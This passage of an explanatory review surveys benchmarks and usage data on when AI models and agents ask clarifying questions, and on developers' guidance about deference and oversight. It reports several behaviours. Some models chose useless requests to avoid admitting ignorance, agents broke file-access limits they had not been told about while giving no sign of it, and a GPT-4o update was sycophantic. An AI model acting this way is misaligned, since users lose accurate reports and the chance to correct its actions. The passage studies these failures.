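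The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent awareness of ambiguity was a tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked. They are several generations old, and the study concerns which fact a user is asking for, a much narrower matter than what the user values.

### Tests in conversation

Newer models ask clarifying questions more often. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. Another model, o3, scored the responses out of ten. For example, it deducted four points if the questions did not address the most important missing information. The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored below 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

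An older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the request, including a word limit. A word limit doesn't supply the information missing from the request, so better grounds for confidence can't explain the fall.

Two other parts of the benchmark relate more directly to people's values. In one, a simulated user asks the assistant to make an important decision for her, such as whether to quit her job, and says she will act on the answer. Models scored 39.2% on average for leaving the decision to her. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. The assistants typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action. This may reflect too much confidence about what is best for her, or just obedience, since she asked for a decision and gave reasons why the assistant should make it.

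In the other scenario, the user states an unusual value, such as a strong preference for palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, like money. Models scored an average of 42.1% for accepting the user's value. An assistant that steers her towards the money may be trusting its prior about what people want over what she has said. Anthropic's models had the lowest average of any developer, at 25.1%, although they did best at leaving decisions to the user. A single level of confidence about people's values would not explain both results.

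People also disagree about how assistants should behave in these situations. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate a sample of responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual raters scored only 0.32 for agreement with the average of the others, while o3 scored 0.58 for agreement with the human average. The researchers note that experienced users may prefer that an assistant make assumptions and answer immediately rather than ask a question.

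*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy et al., 2026) tested how 22 models handle missing facts. The models saw images that lacked necessary information, such as an object hidden behind blocks, which they could ask the user to move. They identified 79.8% of objects in clear images, but their accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower when they had to ask for a better view. For objects behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%.

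The researchers then replaced the useful requests with useless ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a sketch. Some models that had often asked for help kept choosing these requests, and one chose them more often than it had chosen the useful ones (49% of the time, up from 37%). De Min and colleagues conclude that such models were avoiding saying "I do not know" more than seeking information. A request for help is therefore not a reliable sign of justified doubt.

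Training can help if the reward for asking is set correctly. One small model's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 38.6% when a correct answer earned 1 point and a valid request earned 0.75. When both earned 1 point, the model made about 15 requests per problem and rarely gave a correct answer.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models prompted to clarify either ask about every request or ask vague questions that don't recover the missing information. They instead reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer. This reward resembles the information gain used in active reward learning, but it requires training problems with known answers.

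### Tests on longer tasks

An *agent* carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. It can discover that its instructions are incomplete after it has already done work based on a guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked its first on average 43% of the way through, and Claude 50%.

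Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could put questions to a simulated colleague. Success here means solving a task at least once in three attempts:

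| Model and task | Success with full information | Success when it has to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
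| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in success exaggerates how badly the agents judged when to ask, because missing a single gap failed the whole task. An agent that independently resolved each of four gaps 80% of the time would resolve all four 41% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, and no model resolved more than 37% on programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that some agents recognised their uncertainty but made the error anyway. Others held wrong beliefs without noticing any gap, and only these failures look like premature certainty.

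The benchmark mixes missing facts with missing wishes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separated them more clearly. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the limits on what the agent may do either ambiguous or absent. Goals and limits mostly concern what the user wants, and context mostly concerns facts. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work:

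| What was unclear | Agent asked | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous limits | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
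| Missing limits | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so asking could not improve these results. But the figures imply that when the goal was missing, agents that didn't ask succeeded about 16% of the time. Agents with good judgment would rarely go ahead on such odds if they could ask. However, some of these failures did not come from guessing. When GLM-5.3 worked in the Codex harness with the goal missing, 112 of 141 runs ended with the task unfinished and no limits broken, and in 57 of those runs it had not asked anything.

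Agents asked least about limits. When the instructions omitted the limits, agents finished as many tasks as with full instructions, but they broke a rule every time they finished one. The researchers had removed the rule, and sometimes also the label that marked a file as secret, so an agent may have had no reason to suspect a restriction. This weakens the result as evidence of overconfidence. Still, a user who cares about privacy would get a finished report with no sign of how the agent had made it.

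The harness also affected how often the agents asked. The same five models asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A model's rate of asking is therefore not a direct measure of its confidence.

### Claude Code in use

All these tests use invented tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a separate sample, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval, all of which concern what the user wants. Another 33% were to obtain test results, diagnostic information or access such as passwords.

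Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Features of the product may also affect how often it asks. Like the email assistant's data, these data don't show what a user would have said when Claude Code did not ask.

Users' behaviour also changes with experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They can still correct the agent when they don't approve every step, whereas the email assistant's user loses that ability once it stops showing her drafts.

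### What developers tell their assistants

Anthropic publishes a document that describes how Claude should behave, and uses it in training. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, date the new version to 21 January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, tell Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. But Askell and Carlsmith also say that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, so Claude should not ask about every small doubt.

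The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the best response for all of them. This makes Claude's prior about users explicit, but a response that suits most of the thousand may still be wrong for the person who sent the message. The constitution also says Claude should aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, rickmossart quotes this passage and would have liked firmer guidance.

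Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even if it is confident in its reasoning, and should stop if Anthropic genuinely tells it to, though it may object. Askell and Carlsmith explain that the reason is that training is imperfect and could leave Claude with mistaken views. In the off-switch game, a robot that was certain had no reason to defer, and this rule is meant to give Claude one. The rule resembles the proposals that rank deference above the task, but it is less strict because Claude is supposed to weigh its priorities together in an overall judgment.

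OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the baseline principles for its models. According to OpenAI, it explicitly discourages sycophancy. The expert testers of the GPT-4o update knew the document well, but the company still released the update. OpenAI has since said it needs better tests of whether its models follow their principles.

Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. Trinh and colleagues' benchmark results give some idea of how well Claude Opus 4.6 follows the rule about asking, although they did not design the benchmark to test this. The tasks had genuine gaps, and Claude resolved 61% of them in database work and 35% in programming by asking. It may not have noticed some of the others, and an instruction to ask when in doubt would not prevent that.
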